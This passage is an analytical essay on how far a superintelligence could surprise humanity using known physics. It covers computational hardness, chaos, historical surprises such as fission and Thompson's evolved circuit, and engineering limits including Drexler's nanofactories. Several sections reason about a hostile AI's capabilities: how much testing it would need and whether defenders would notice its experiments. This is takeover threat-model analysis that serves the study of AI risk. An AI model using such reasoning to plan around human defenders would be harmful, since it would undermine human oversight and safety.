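The Hubbard model also shows that we can know a system's laws and still understand little of its behaviour. Its rules fit in a sentence, and many physicists think it contains the essentials of high-temperature superconductivity, but physicists have been arguing about how it behaves since 1963.

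Schuch and Verstraete's theorem requires greater accuracy as the system grows. They point out that much lower accuracy is usually enough, which is why DFT works so well in practice. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) adds that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a limit exists but not where it lies. Schuch and Verstraete's proof also needs a different magnetic field at each site, which ordinary molecules do not have. In 2022 Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues proved a similar result without magnetic fields, for electrons restricted to a fixed set of possible states, so the fields are not the only source of hardness.

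The way materials form also gives a reason to think that useful ones are rarely worst cases. Cooling is a quantum process, and a large enough quantum computer could simulate it step by step. If no quantum computer could find a material's lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the material would not reach that state by cooling either. It would get stuck in another arrangement, as glass does. A material that reliably forms the same crystal is therefore probably one of the easier cases, at least for a quantum computer whose user knows how the material formed.

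A second theorem appears even more discouraging. It concerns a material's spectral gap, the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest, which largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm, however much computing power it has, can determine for every possible set of rules governing neighbouring particles whether a material has a gap.

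They proved it by building a computer program into the rules of an imaginary material. The material's lowest-energy state contains a record of every step of the program, and its energy goes up slightly if the program ever stops. A pattern of tiles that never repeats makes room for many copies of the program, so these small increases add up instead of fading away as the material gets larger. The material has a gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, so no algorithm can tell for every such material whether it has a gap.

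The usual way of studying matter, which is to simulate larger and larger pieces and extrapolate, would fail for such a material. It would look gapless at every size tried, until a gap suddenly appeared at a size no general method can calculate in advance. But Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their materials are highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the proof requires the material to be infinitely large. A real sample is finite, so its gap is computable in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

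Recent work suggests that some of this behaviour is also fragile. Physicists later extended the theorem to chains of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, show that adding an arbitrarily weak influence to each particle makes the question decidable for the chains in that proof. Real materials always have small imperfections, so there is reason to doubt that anyone will meet this obstacle in a laboratory. However, the result covers only one construction and one kind of disturbance, and the general limit stands. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes better and better upper limits on the gap deep inside a material, but proves that no general algorithm can do the same for lower limits.

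### More is different

Anderson's *More is different* appeared in 1972, long before these theorems, and its argument doesn't depend on them. As Luu and Meißner emphasise, Anderson fully accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied that someone who knew the laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He thought each new level of complexity can require "a whole new conceptual structure".

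One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws treat the pyramid and its mirror image the same way, and the molecule doesn't stay in either form, because the nitrogen atom passes through the base and back tens of billions of times a second. In a large molecule such as sugar, the same kind of change would take so long that it never happens. Chemists therefore have to treat left-handed and right-handed sugar as different substances, although the equations for the electrons and nuclei are the same for both. The idea of a molecule with a fixed handedness is very useful, but a physicist who looked only at the equations would have no obvious reason to think of it.

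*The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) went further, claiming that nobody could solve the basic equation accurately for more than about ten particles and that no future computer would change this. That was too pessimistic about approximations, since chemists now reach chemical accuracy for many molecules with dozens of electrons. The paper's other criticism, which has held up better, is that chemists adjust their approximations to fit experiments, so the approximations are least reliable when there are few experiments and the behaviour has no precedent. An inventor of a radically new material would be in that situation. Skala's larger errors on molecules unlike those in its training data are a mild example of the same problem.

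Laughlin and Pines also described behaviour that is easy to predict with the right concept. Sound travels through every crystal, and physicists can explain why from the regular spacing of the atoms, without solving the equations for the electrons. The details affect how fast the sound travels but not whether it does. So a superintelligence much better than us at inventing concepts could sometimes make predictions without solving the many-electron problem, as physicists have done. But it is hard to know which concept applies to a new material, and physicists have usually learned this from experiments.

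### Chaos and missing facts

The many-electron problem would exist even if physicists knew the state of every particle. Chaos is a separate limit, which comes from not knowing the starting point exactly. Highfield describes how Henri Poincaré came across it around 1890 while correcting an error in his prize-winning essay on three bodies attracting one another by gravity. Their motion follows Newton's laws exactly, but a tiny error in their starting positions can grow until the prediction is worthless.

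In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as precisely extends useful predictions by only two days, and measuring them a thousand times as precisely extends them by about 20. Weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Detailed forecasts lose most of their value after roughly two weeks. No amount of intelligence can recover information that nobody measured, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions.

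Chaos may limit what a superintelligence could do less than some people think, even if human brains are chaotic, because an agent can watch and correct as well as predict. A pilot, for example, can land safely in gusts that nobody forecast. An engineer can design a system to avoid chaotic conditions, or to exploit them, since a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft already in orbit near the Earth through the tail of a comet with very little fuel.

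Chaos is also less of a problem for materials than for weather. The molecules in a glass of water move chaotically, so nobody can predict where any one of them will be a second from now. But the water's boiling point depends on averages over enormous numbers of molecules, and these averages are stable.

Matter can surprise us even when we know its laws, because we may not know exactly what a sample contains. Replacing one atom in 100,000 with boron makes pure silicon conduct electricity millions of times better at room temperature. An AI with a perfect solution to the Schrödinger equation could not predict how well a particular piece of silicon conducts unless it knew what impurities the piece contained.

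### Who gains from the difficulty?

Because these calculations are difficult, we can know the laws governing ordinary matter without knowing everything they allow. Our knowledge of the laws therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence doing something astonishing with ordinary matter. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible molecules the size of a typical drug, and they have made only a minute fraction of them. People defending against a hostile AI could not draw up a complete list of the substances or devices it might make.

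To design a revolutionary machine in its head and have it work first time, a superintelligence would need reliable calculations. For unfamiliar materials they aren't reliable, and errors accumulate. If a design depends on 20 separate predictions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the design has about a 12 per cent chance of working. At 99 per cent each, it has an 82 per cent chance.

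Better approximations would help one side more than the other. Suppose one candidate material in 10,000 has some valuable property, and an AI screens a million candidates by calculation before testing the promising ones in a laboratory. If the calculation passes 90 per cent of the good candidates, the number of tests depends mainly on how many candidates without the property also pass.

| Useless candidates that pass | Candidates left to test | Tests per success |
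|---|---|---|
| All (no screening) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,100 | 112 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,100 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 190 | 2 |

Even a mediocre calculation cuts the number of tests per success by a factor of about 90. An inventor needs to find only one material that works, and can stay with the types of material for which the calculations are most reliable. The same calculation is much less useful to a defender who wants to be sure that nothing dangerous exists, because it misses 10 of the 100 materials that have the property.

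The inventor's advantage disappears without testing. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each needing a new material chosen with the best calculation in the table. Each material has slightly less than an even chance of working, so the chance that all ten work the first time is less than one in a thousand. Testing candidates for each part separately would take only about 20 tests in total. A superintelligence might therefore need very few experiments by our standards, but still need some. Experiments take time and equipment, and people may notice them.

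The inventor would need somewhat more tests than the table suggests. An AI that picks the candidate with the best predicted performance out of millions will often pick one whose performance was overestimated. The problem grows with the number of candidates. Luise and colleagues mention that current screening already selects many candidates that then fail in the laboratory.

How far the balance could shift depends on where more accurate data would come from. For ordinary molecules, slow but reliable calculations can supply as much training data as someone is willing to pay for, and Skala has kept improving as its training set has grown. No theorem rules out a superintelligence reaching chemical accuracy for nearly all such molecules without experiments. For materials whose electrons interact strongly, including high-temperature superconductors, no method on ordinary computers is reliable enough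 to provide the data. A superintelligence would have to invent a better method, build much larger quantum computers, or make the materials and measure them.

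## What do past technological surprises show?

If known laws leave this much room for surprise, the history of technology should contain examples. For each well-documented case, it helps to ask whether the surprise depended on a new fundamental law, whether anyone predicted it, and how long it took to become usable.

### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of nuclear physics at a scientific meeting in Leicester. *Nature*'s report of the session, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), records his warning that hopes of getting power from nuclear reactions were "the merest moonshine". The evidence supported him, because the experiments used far more energy than they released. Physicists mostly split nuclei by firing charged particles at them, but the particles usually lost their energy to electrons along the way, and thousands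 missed for every one that hit a nucleus.

The same report calls the neutron, discovered the year before, a very powerful weapon of research. A neutron has no charge, so electrons hardly slow it down and nuclei don't repel it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. As he crossed a street (the next day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*), he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

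Szilard had foreseen the nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element would sustain one. He first considered beryllium, because the published masses of nuclei implied that its nucleus had enough energy to break apart. The published mass of helium turned out to be wrong, and beryllium can't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard thought £2,000 would be enough to test all 92 elements, but other physicists showed no enthusiasm.

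In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium by firing neutrons at it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result by comparing the nucleus to a drop of liquid. In uranium, the repulsion between 92 protons almost cancels the surface tension that holds the drop together, so one extra neutron can make it stretch and split.

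Even then, experts doubted that a chain reaction would work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", by which he meant a probability of about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote. Fermi later directed the construction of the first reactor, which started up on 2 December 1942. It contained about 50 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide and more than 300 tonnes of graphite. The graphite had to be purer than usual, because traces of boron in ordinary graphite absorbed too many neutrons.

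Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he mistook its limits for the limits of nuclear energy, even though no law of physics ruled out other methods.

### Copper-oxide superconductors

Physicists made a similar mistake about superconductors. In the standard theory, published in 1957, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which move without resistance. In 1968 William McMillan used this theory to estimate the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct. A stronger attraction between the electrons raises this temperature at first, but it also softens the crystal and slows the vibrations, which lowers the temperature again. For the most promising family of materials he considered, McMillan calculated a maximum of about 40 kelvin, or −233 °C. The record reached 23 kelvin in 1973 and stayed there for 13 years, and many physicists came to expect a limit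 of about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen that began to lose its electrical resistance at about 35 kelvin. By early 1987 another team had reached 93 kelvin with a related material. Liquid nitrogen is cold enough to make that material superconduct, and it is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

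No theory had predicted the new superconductors. Researchers had a well-known rule of thumb to avoid oxides, magnetic materials and insulators, but these came from magnetic, insulating oxides. Bednorz and Müller looked there because Müller expected electrons in some oxides to interact unusually strongly with the crystal. But many physicists now think that something other than the crystal's vibrations pairs the electrons. After 40 years they still disagree about what that is, though nobody has needed a new particle or force to explain the pairing.

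The materials were slow to become useful because they are brittle and current flows poorly from one crystal grain to the next unless the grains line up within a few degrees. Manufacturers sold them in filters for mobile-phone base stations from the 1990s. In 2008, a high-voltage superconducting cable began carrying power in a commercial grid on Long Island.

McMillan's estimate also proved too low for the mechanism it assumed. Under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, a compound of hydrogen and sulphur becomes a superconductor at 203 kelvin, apparently through ordinary vibrations. This time, better calculations allowed theorists in China to publish a prediction of about 200 kelvin in 2014, before experimenters in Germany reported the result in 2015.

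### A crystal and a bomb

Abbott Laboratories began selling the HIV drug ritonavir in 1996, in capsules that held it in solution. In 1998, after about 240 batches without trouble, some capsules began to fail a routine test of how well they dissolved. A second crystal form of the drug had appeared in them. It was more stable than the known form and much less soluble, so the body would have absorbed less of it.

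The molecule has to bend into an unusual shape to fit into the new crystal, so the crystal rarely starts to form by itself, but a speck of it acts as a template for other molecules. The new form soon spread through the factory. It also appeared at a plant in Italy after staff who had handled it in the United States visited. Abbott had to stop selling the capsules, and patients took an unpleasant-tasting liquid until a new capsule arrived in 1999. Chemists had long known that many substances have more than one crystal form, but they could not have predicted when ritonavir's next one would appear. Two groups independently found a third form in 2022.

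On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 million tonnes of TNT but got 15 million, because they had neglected an important nuclear reaction. Fallout reached more than 200 people on nearby islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The reaction obeyed laws that the designers knew, and laboratory measurements could have revealed its importance, but nobody realised that it was worth checking.

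### Designs that engineers would have rejected

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that was evolved, rather than designed by an engineer, to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and only 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these restrictions.

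The wiring of the 100 cells depended on 1,800 bits, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. A program started with 50 random circuits, loaded each onto the real chip, and measured for five seconds how differently the circuit responded to the two tones. It then produced 50 more by combining and randomly changing the better ones. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit worked with no fault that Thompson could see. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project.

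To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and watched for any change. The circuit performed worse when he did this to certain cells that had no connection to its output. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital engineers normally treat such effects as faults and design chips to suppress them. An engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would have removed those cells as useless and damaged the circuit.

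The circuit was consistent with textbook electromagnetism. It was surprising because silicon has physical effects that are left out of the simplified model in which a cell is either on or off. The program could find these effects because it tested every circuit on real hardware. As a result, the circuit suited one patch of silicon and performed less well on another part of the same chip.

Later programs have designed physics experiments, mostly by searching in simulation. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes how this work began. Mario Krenn, then a student, was in a group that could not find a layout for a quantum experiment. He represented the available components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a search program and left it running overnight, and the next day it had a solution. A review in *Nature*, *Designing physics experiments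 with artificial intelligence* (2026), presents the field as a search for the best of a vast number of hardware configurations.

The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors in the United States send laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measure how a passing wave changes their lengths, by less than the width of a proton. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searches for new detector designs. To make the search manageable, the program starts with a large grid of these parts. It can make any mirror almost fully transparent, which in effect removes it, so it can change the layout just by adjusting numbers.

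The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed an optimised version of LIGO's planned successor. One design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect events about four times as far away, in a volume of space nearly 70 times as large.

These gains exist only in simulation, and the main comparison leaves out noise from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors. When Krenn and colleagues calculated that noise for simplified versions of their best designs, it was "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities, so they had to lengthen the cavities and optimise again. When they tested designs at too few frequencies, the program produced detectors that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. Thompson's program could exploit only real effects, but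 a program that works in simulation can also exploit the simulation's mistakes. A superintelligence designing machines without building them would face the same risk.

Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the first designs were "not comprehensible by people". His team took months to understand one that sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. The design probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. He estimates that using the idea from the start would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive.

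Krenn and colleagues explain how several AI-designed experiments work, so the title of an article in the German magazine Spektrum, *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more"), is an exaggeration. According to Scientific American, they needed days or weeks to understand the results of Krenn's early program, MELVIN, but could understand those of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, explain that THESEUS draws each experiment as a network and removes every part it doesn't need. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes newer work in which language models produce general solutions that researchers can examine and apply to new problems.

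Some computer-designed experiments have also worked in the laboratory. One links two particles of light that have never met. Physicists had used essentially the same design for this since 1993, but a program from Krenn's group found a simpler one by borrowing from another area of optics. When Krenn first saw it, he was convinced it must be wrong. As Quanta Magazine reports, a team in China built the experiment and confirmed in December 2024 that it works.

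### Three false alarms

In the early 1960s Soviet scientists reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes turned into a thicker liquid that froze at about −40 °C. American researchers confirmed the effect in 1969 and named the liquid polywater. One scientist warned in *Nature* that a little of it might convert all the water on Earth. But the tubes yielded only tiny samples, and these were full of impurities. Denis Rousseau at Bell Labs showed that his own sweat had a spectrum very similar to that of polywater. Boris Deryagin, the main champion of polywater, conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

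With both polywater and ritonavir, a more stable form was thought to spread by contact. Richard Feynman is said to have objected that if polywater existed, some animal would drink water, excrete polywater and live on the energy released. Water has been everywhere on Earth for billions of years, so a more stable form that spread easily should have taken over long ago. Ritonavir had existed for only a few years, and its other crystal forms had never had a chance to arise in nature. Molecules invented by a superintelligence would often be like ritonavir, with no long natural history to rule out a more stable form.

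On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by using a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water (water made with deuterium). Muons make room-temperature fusion possible, but this experiment had none, and deuterium nuclei are normally farther apart in palladium than in deuterium gas. Ordinary deuterium fusion with an output of one watt would also release about a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill anyone who stayed nearby for long. Most laboratories that repeated the experiment found neither extra heat nor radiation. By November a panel for the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for the claim.

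In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at temperatures up to about 127 °C. A video showed a piece of it partly floating above a magnet. Within four weeks other laboratories had found explanations that did not involve superconductivity. The samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 °C, and weak ordinary magnetism could account for the floating. Pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

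The claim that LK-99 was a superconductor was not obviously more absurd than Bednorz and Müller's 1986 report of superconductivity in a ceramic. Both came from small teams and contradicted what most experts expected. The difference was that a group in Tokyo reproduced the ceramic result before the end of 1986, while nobody could reproduce superconductivity in LK-99.

### The answers side by side

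| Case | New fundamental law needed? | Had anyone predicted it? | Time to become usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | No, given the neutron and nuclear forces | Partly: Szilard foresaw a chain reaction but not the element | 4 years to a reactor, 13 to electricity |
| Copper-oxide superconductors, 1986 | None so far | No; theory suggested a lower limit | About 10 years for filters, 22 for a cable in a commercial grid |
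| Ritonavir's second form, 1998 | No | Only as a general possibility | Not useful, but disrupted production at once |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | No | No; the yield was 2.5 times the forecast | Took effect at once |
| Thompson's circuit, 1997 | No | No; many expected failure | 2 to 3 weeks, but never a product |
| AI-designed experiments | No | Sometimes: one detector used old theory | About 3 years for the entanglement experiment; detectors not built |
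| Polywater, 1960s | Not obviously, if real | No | Never; its champion conceded after about a decade |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Probably, if real | Two chemists made a similar claim in 1926 and withdrew it | Never; official panel unconvinced after 8 months |
| LK-99, 2023 | No, if real | No established theory did | Never; largely refuted within 4 weeks |

None of the six real surprises needed a law that was unknown at the time. Cold fusion, the only case in the table that probably would have needed one, was a false alarm. In the terms used at the start, the superconductors and Thompson's circuit were mainly unknown consequences of known laws, while the surprise at Castle Bravo came from an unknown fact.

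The delays depended mostly on how much people still had to build. Castle Bravo and ritonavir had immediate effects because the bomb and the factory already existed, and Thompson's chip could already accept any new wiring. Fission and the new superconductors needed materials that nobody yet knew how to make in the right form. Better reasoning could have saved some of that time. An abler physicist might have discovered fission four years earlier from Fermi's 1934 results, but someone would still have had to make hundreds of tonnes of pure graphite.

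A predicted limit deserves more trust if it follows from the laws of physics than if it describes the best method anyone has thought of. Rutherford and McMillan each based a limit on one mechanism, and others turned out to exist. The physicists who doubted cold fusion relied partly on well-tested rules about what fusion produces, and they were right. But people often can't tell which kind of limit they have. McMillan's estimate came from a calculation based on an accepted theory, so it probably looked more solid than it was.

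### Surprising results and surprising methods

Fission and the copper oxides changed what people thought was possible. Before 1986, a physicist listing what engineers might achieve would probably have left out a superconductor cooled with liquid nitrogen. The entanglement experiment instead used a new method to get a result that everyone already knew was achievable. Thompson's circuit was mostly the same kind of surprise, since other circuits could already tell two tones apart, though few people expected 100 cells without a clock to do it.

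Surprising methods come closest to what Yudkowsky means by strong uncontainability, in which we wouldn't expect a strategy to work even if someone showed it to us. Krenn thought a correct design was wrong, and an engineer would have thrown away parts that Thompson's circuit needed. Both are like the tenth-century reader with the air-conditioner blueprint, but neither case involved an unknown law. Their cases are also milder than his, because specialists could check that the designs worked, and Krenn's group could use physics they already knew to find out why.

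The distinction between surprising methods and surprising results matters for defending against a hostile superintelligence. If only its methods are surprising, a defender can still protect the things it might attack. A guard who knows that thieves want the contents of a safe can put an alarm inside it without knowing how they will break in. This doesn't work against a result the defender has never imagined. Even a familiar result can be unexpectedly large, as it was for people downwind of the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

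### How much can nine chosen cases support?

These cases are famous because they were surprising, so they can't show how often surprises happen. They also leave out the many discoveries that never became useful, which makes the delays in the table look shorter than is typical. Polywater, cold fusion and LK-99 give some idea of what a more complete list would contain, but they too are included because they became famous.

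The dates are a bigger problem, because all six real surprises happened in 1938 or later, when physicists already knew about every particle that makes up stable atoms. A sample from the 1890s would include radioactivity, which depended on nuclear forces that nobody knew about when it was discovered in 1896. Doctors were treating patients with radium within about ten years. The table contains no new laws, which fits Carroll's view that fundamental discoveries since the pion have hardly affected technology but is not independent evidence for it, because anyone who chose cases from this period would probably have found the same thing.

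Even a random sample of six would be too small to settle the matter. If 39 per cent of all major surprises depended on new fundamental laws, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of drawing six that didn't. A better study would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every physics and chemistry Nobel Prize since 1950, and classify each discovery before looking at the totals.

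These cases are better evidence that technological surprises can happen than of how often they do. Thompson's circuit alone refutes the claim that known physical laws leave no room for designs that baffle experts.

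## How far could engineering go within the known laws?

If no useful new law turns up, a superintelligence will have to build within the same physical limits as everyone else. People can calculate many of these limits today without knowing how it thinks. Comparing these limits with the performance of existing machines and living things shows how much engineering could still improve, which varies enormously between tasks.

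### Limits that apply to every builder

Energy is conserved, so every machine needs a source of it. A chemical fuel and the oxygen it burns with release around 10⁷ joules per kilogram, because each new bond contributes only a few electronvolts. Nuclear reactions release around 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. A better battery can't close that gap, because chemistry doesn't change atomic nuclei. Bright sunlight delivers about a kilowatt per square metre, so even a superintelligence would need at least a square kilometre for a solar power station on the ground with an output of a gigawatt.

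Under the second law of thermodynamics, heat never flows from a cold place to a hot one unless something drives it. This sets a ceiling for the air conditioner. The most heat it can remove per joule of electricity is

T_room / (T_outside − T_room)

with both temperatures in kelvin. For a room at 25 °C and outdoor air at 35 °C, this comes to about 30 joules. A good household unit removes three to five, so even a superintelligence could make it at most about ten times as efficient.

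That limit assumes that the heat must go into the outdoor air. In 2014 researchers at Stanford University tested a mirror-like panel that stayed about 5 °C cooler than the surrounding air in direct sunlight, without electricity. The panel gives off infrared light at wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere, so its heat escapes into space, which is far colder than the outdoor air. The panel obeys the second law, but someone who had used the formula to predict the best possible way to cool a house would have been wrong, because the formula covers only one way of doing it.

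The speed of light limits how well a large system can coordinate. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth along the surface. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay is like a wait of about 19 hours. The parts of a superintelligence spread across the planet would therefore have to act mostly on their own.

Computing has a minimum energy requirement too. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), switching one logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules. That is about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum, and fetching one bit from main memory takes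 more than a billion times the minimum.

Even Landauer's limit can be avoided, because it applies only when a computer discards information, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains. A computer has no known minimum energy per step if its inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs and its circuits change gradually enough.

### Feynman's speck of dust

In December 1959 Richard Feynman gave a lecture about how small the existing laws of physics would let people make things. He said he was not proposing anti-gravity, which would be possible "only if the laws are not what we think".

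Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, estimated that the world's libraries held about 24 million different books, or 10¹⁵ bits of information. He allowed 100 atoms per bit, for a total of 10¹⁷ atoms. In metal, they would form a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide, the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. He knew this allowance was cautious because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

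Engineers are still far from the storage density of Feynman's speck. A two-terabyte microSD card has a volume of about 165 cubic millimetres, and the speck would hold about five million times as much per cubic millimetre. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their book, and conclude that Feynman came within three orders of magnitude. But they take the card's storage element to be 0.6 millimetres on each side, when the memory chips inside are about a centimetre across. Correcting this helps their wider argument because it leaves more room for improvement.

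Feynman was less successful at predicting how people would build things that small. He suggested building mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, using them to build hands a quarter of that size, and so on. Six rounds would make the tools about 4,000 times smaller, and if each set of hands made ten copies, the last round would produce a million sets. He recognized that parts this small would stick to one another, and that each round would need more precise tools than the last. Nobody built tiny factories this way, and chip makers instead learned to print billions of components at once with light.

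He also offered two prizes of $1,000. Within a year, an engineer using ordinary hand tools won the prize for a motor smaller than 1/64 of an inch. The prize for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times went unclaimed until 1985. The laws of physics allowed both, so knowing them was not enough to predict which would take longer.

### Factories that position molecules

Feynman ended by asking what would happen if people could place atoms one by one. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed this idea into a proposal for molecular manufacturing, most fully in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object they were building, a process called mechanosynthesis.

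Small machines can work very fast. A metre-long arm whose tip moves at a metre per second takes about a second per movement, while a micrometre-long arm moving at the same speed takes about a microsecond. In letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler argued that making a factory's moving parts a million times smaller would therefore multiply its output per kilogram by a million. He expected suitable reactions to work about as reliably as the switches in a computer.

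According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a nanofactory might sit on a desk. It would take in simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas or acetylene, and build large objects out of diamond-like material with every atom in its planned position. It would need electricity and cooling. It could also make another nanofactory, which is why people who worry about superintelligence pay so much attention to the idea.

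### What cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-copying factories must be possible because algae exist. An alga is a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, runs on sunlight and can double its numbers in less than a day. It contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions and join amino acids into almost any protein. Some proteins then make other materials, such as wood and bone.

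They add that evolution has left much better designs unreached, and give three reasons:

- Selection is slow. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (For a million they give 2,763, but the same formula gives about 920.)
- Every new design starts as a small change to an old one. A nerve in the giraffe's neck runs all the way down to the heart and back up to the throat, because the route was short in its fishlike ancestors.
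- Changes that help only in combination rarely come together. If five genes each occur in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

Proteins are also weak. Strong bonds link the amino acids in the chain, but much weaker forces hold the folded chain in shape. That suits evolution, because a small change to a loosely held molecule often gives a slightly different molecule that still works. An engineer doesn't need molecules that tolerate small changes in this way, and could use stronger materials.

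Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a better design is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas worked out in 1998. It is a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank one micrometre wide, filled with oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. In theory, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but doubt that every alternative to a natural red blood cell would fail.

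Algae prove that the laws of physics allow small, solar-powered, self-copying factories, but they don't prove that such factories can work without water or build things out of diamond.

Evolution has come fairly close to the limit of efficiency for at least one task, so the claim that life is nowhere near such limits is also too broad. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017) extends Landauer's limit to the work of a ribosome and finds that it uses only about 26 times the minimum energy. The true gap is probably smaller, because the estimated minimum leaves out some unavoidable energy use. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, are much further from the limit, and the same paper cites estimates that they use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum.

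The room for improvement in human technology is just as uneven.

| Task | Limit or careful estimate | Achieved so far | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an air conditioner removes per joule (25 °C room, 35 °C outdoors) | 30 joules | 3 to 5 joules | 6 to 10 times |
| Strength of a material under tension | about 100 gigapascals, for carbon bonds | 2 to 3 gigapascals, for strong steel wire | 30 to 50 times |
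| Energy to switch a logic gate that erases one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more | at least 35,000 times |
| Bits stored per cubic millimetre | 5 × 10¹⁷, by Feynman's estimate | about 10¹¹, in a memory card | 5 million times |

Energy and raw materials also limit self-copying machines. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Drexler's factories could double in number every hour. Suppose a layer of them one micrometre thick covers the ground and makes diamond from carbon dioxide in the air. Building another layer would require at least 115,000 joules per square metre. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and an efficiency of 20 per cent, that would take about 50 minutes, so doubling every hour is just about possible at first. But adding machines doesn't increase the sunlight, so growth then stops being exponential. Adding a millimetre would take more than a month, and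 the air above each square metre contains only enough carbon for about half a millimetre.

*Grey goo is unlikely* raises further problems for tiny machines that are supposed to outdo living cells. Large temperature differences don't last at small scales, so a machine could not melt its materials as a 3D printer does. A hot spot one micrometre wide in water cools in roughly ten microseconds. Scarce ingredients also slow growth, as a lack of iron often does for algae and bacteria. A machine made almost entirely of carbon would avoid the iron shortage, but chemists find carbon very hard to assemble.

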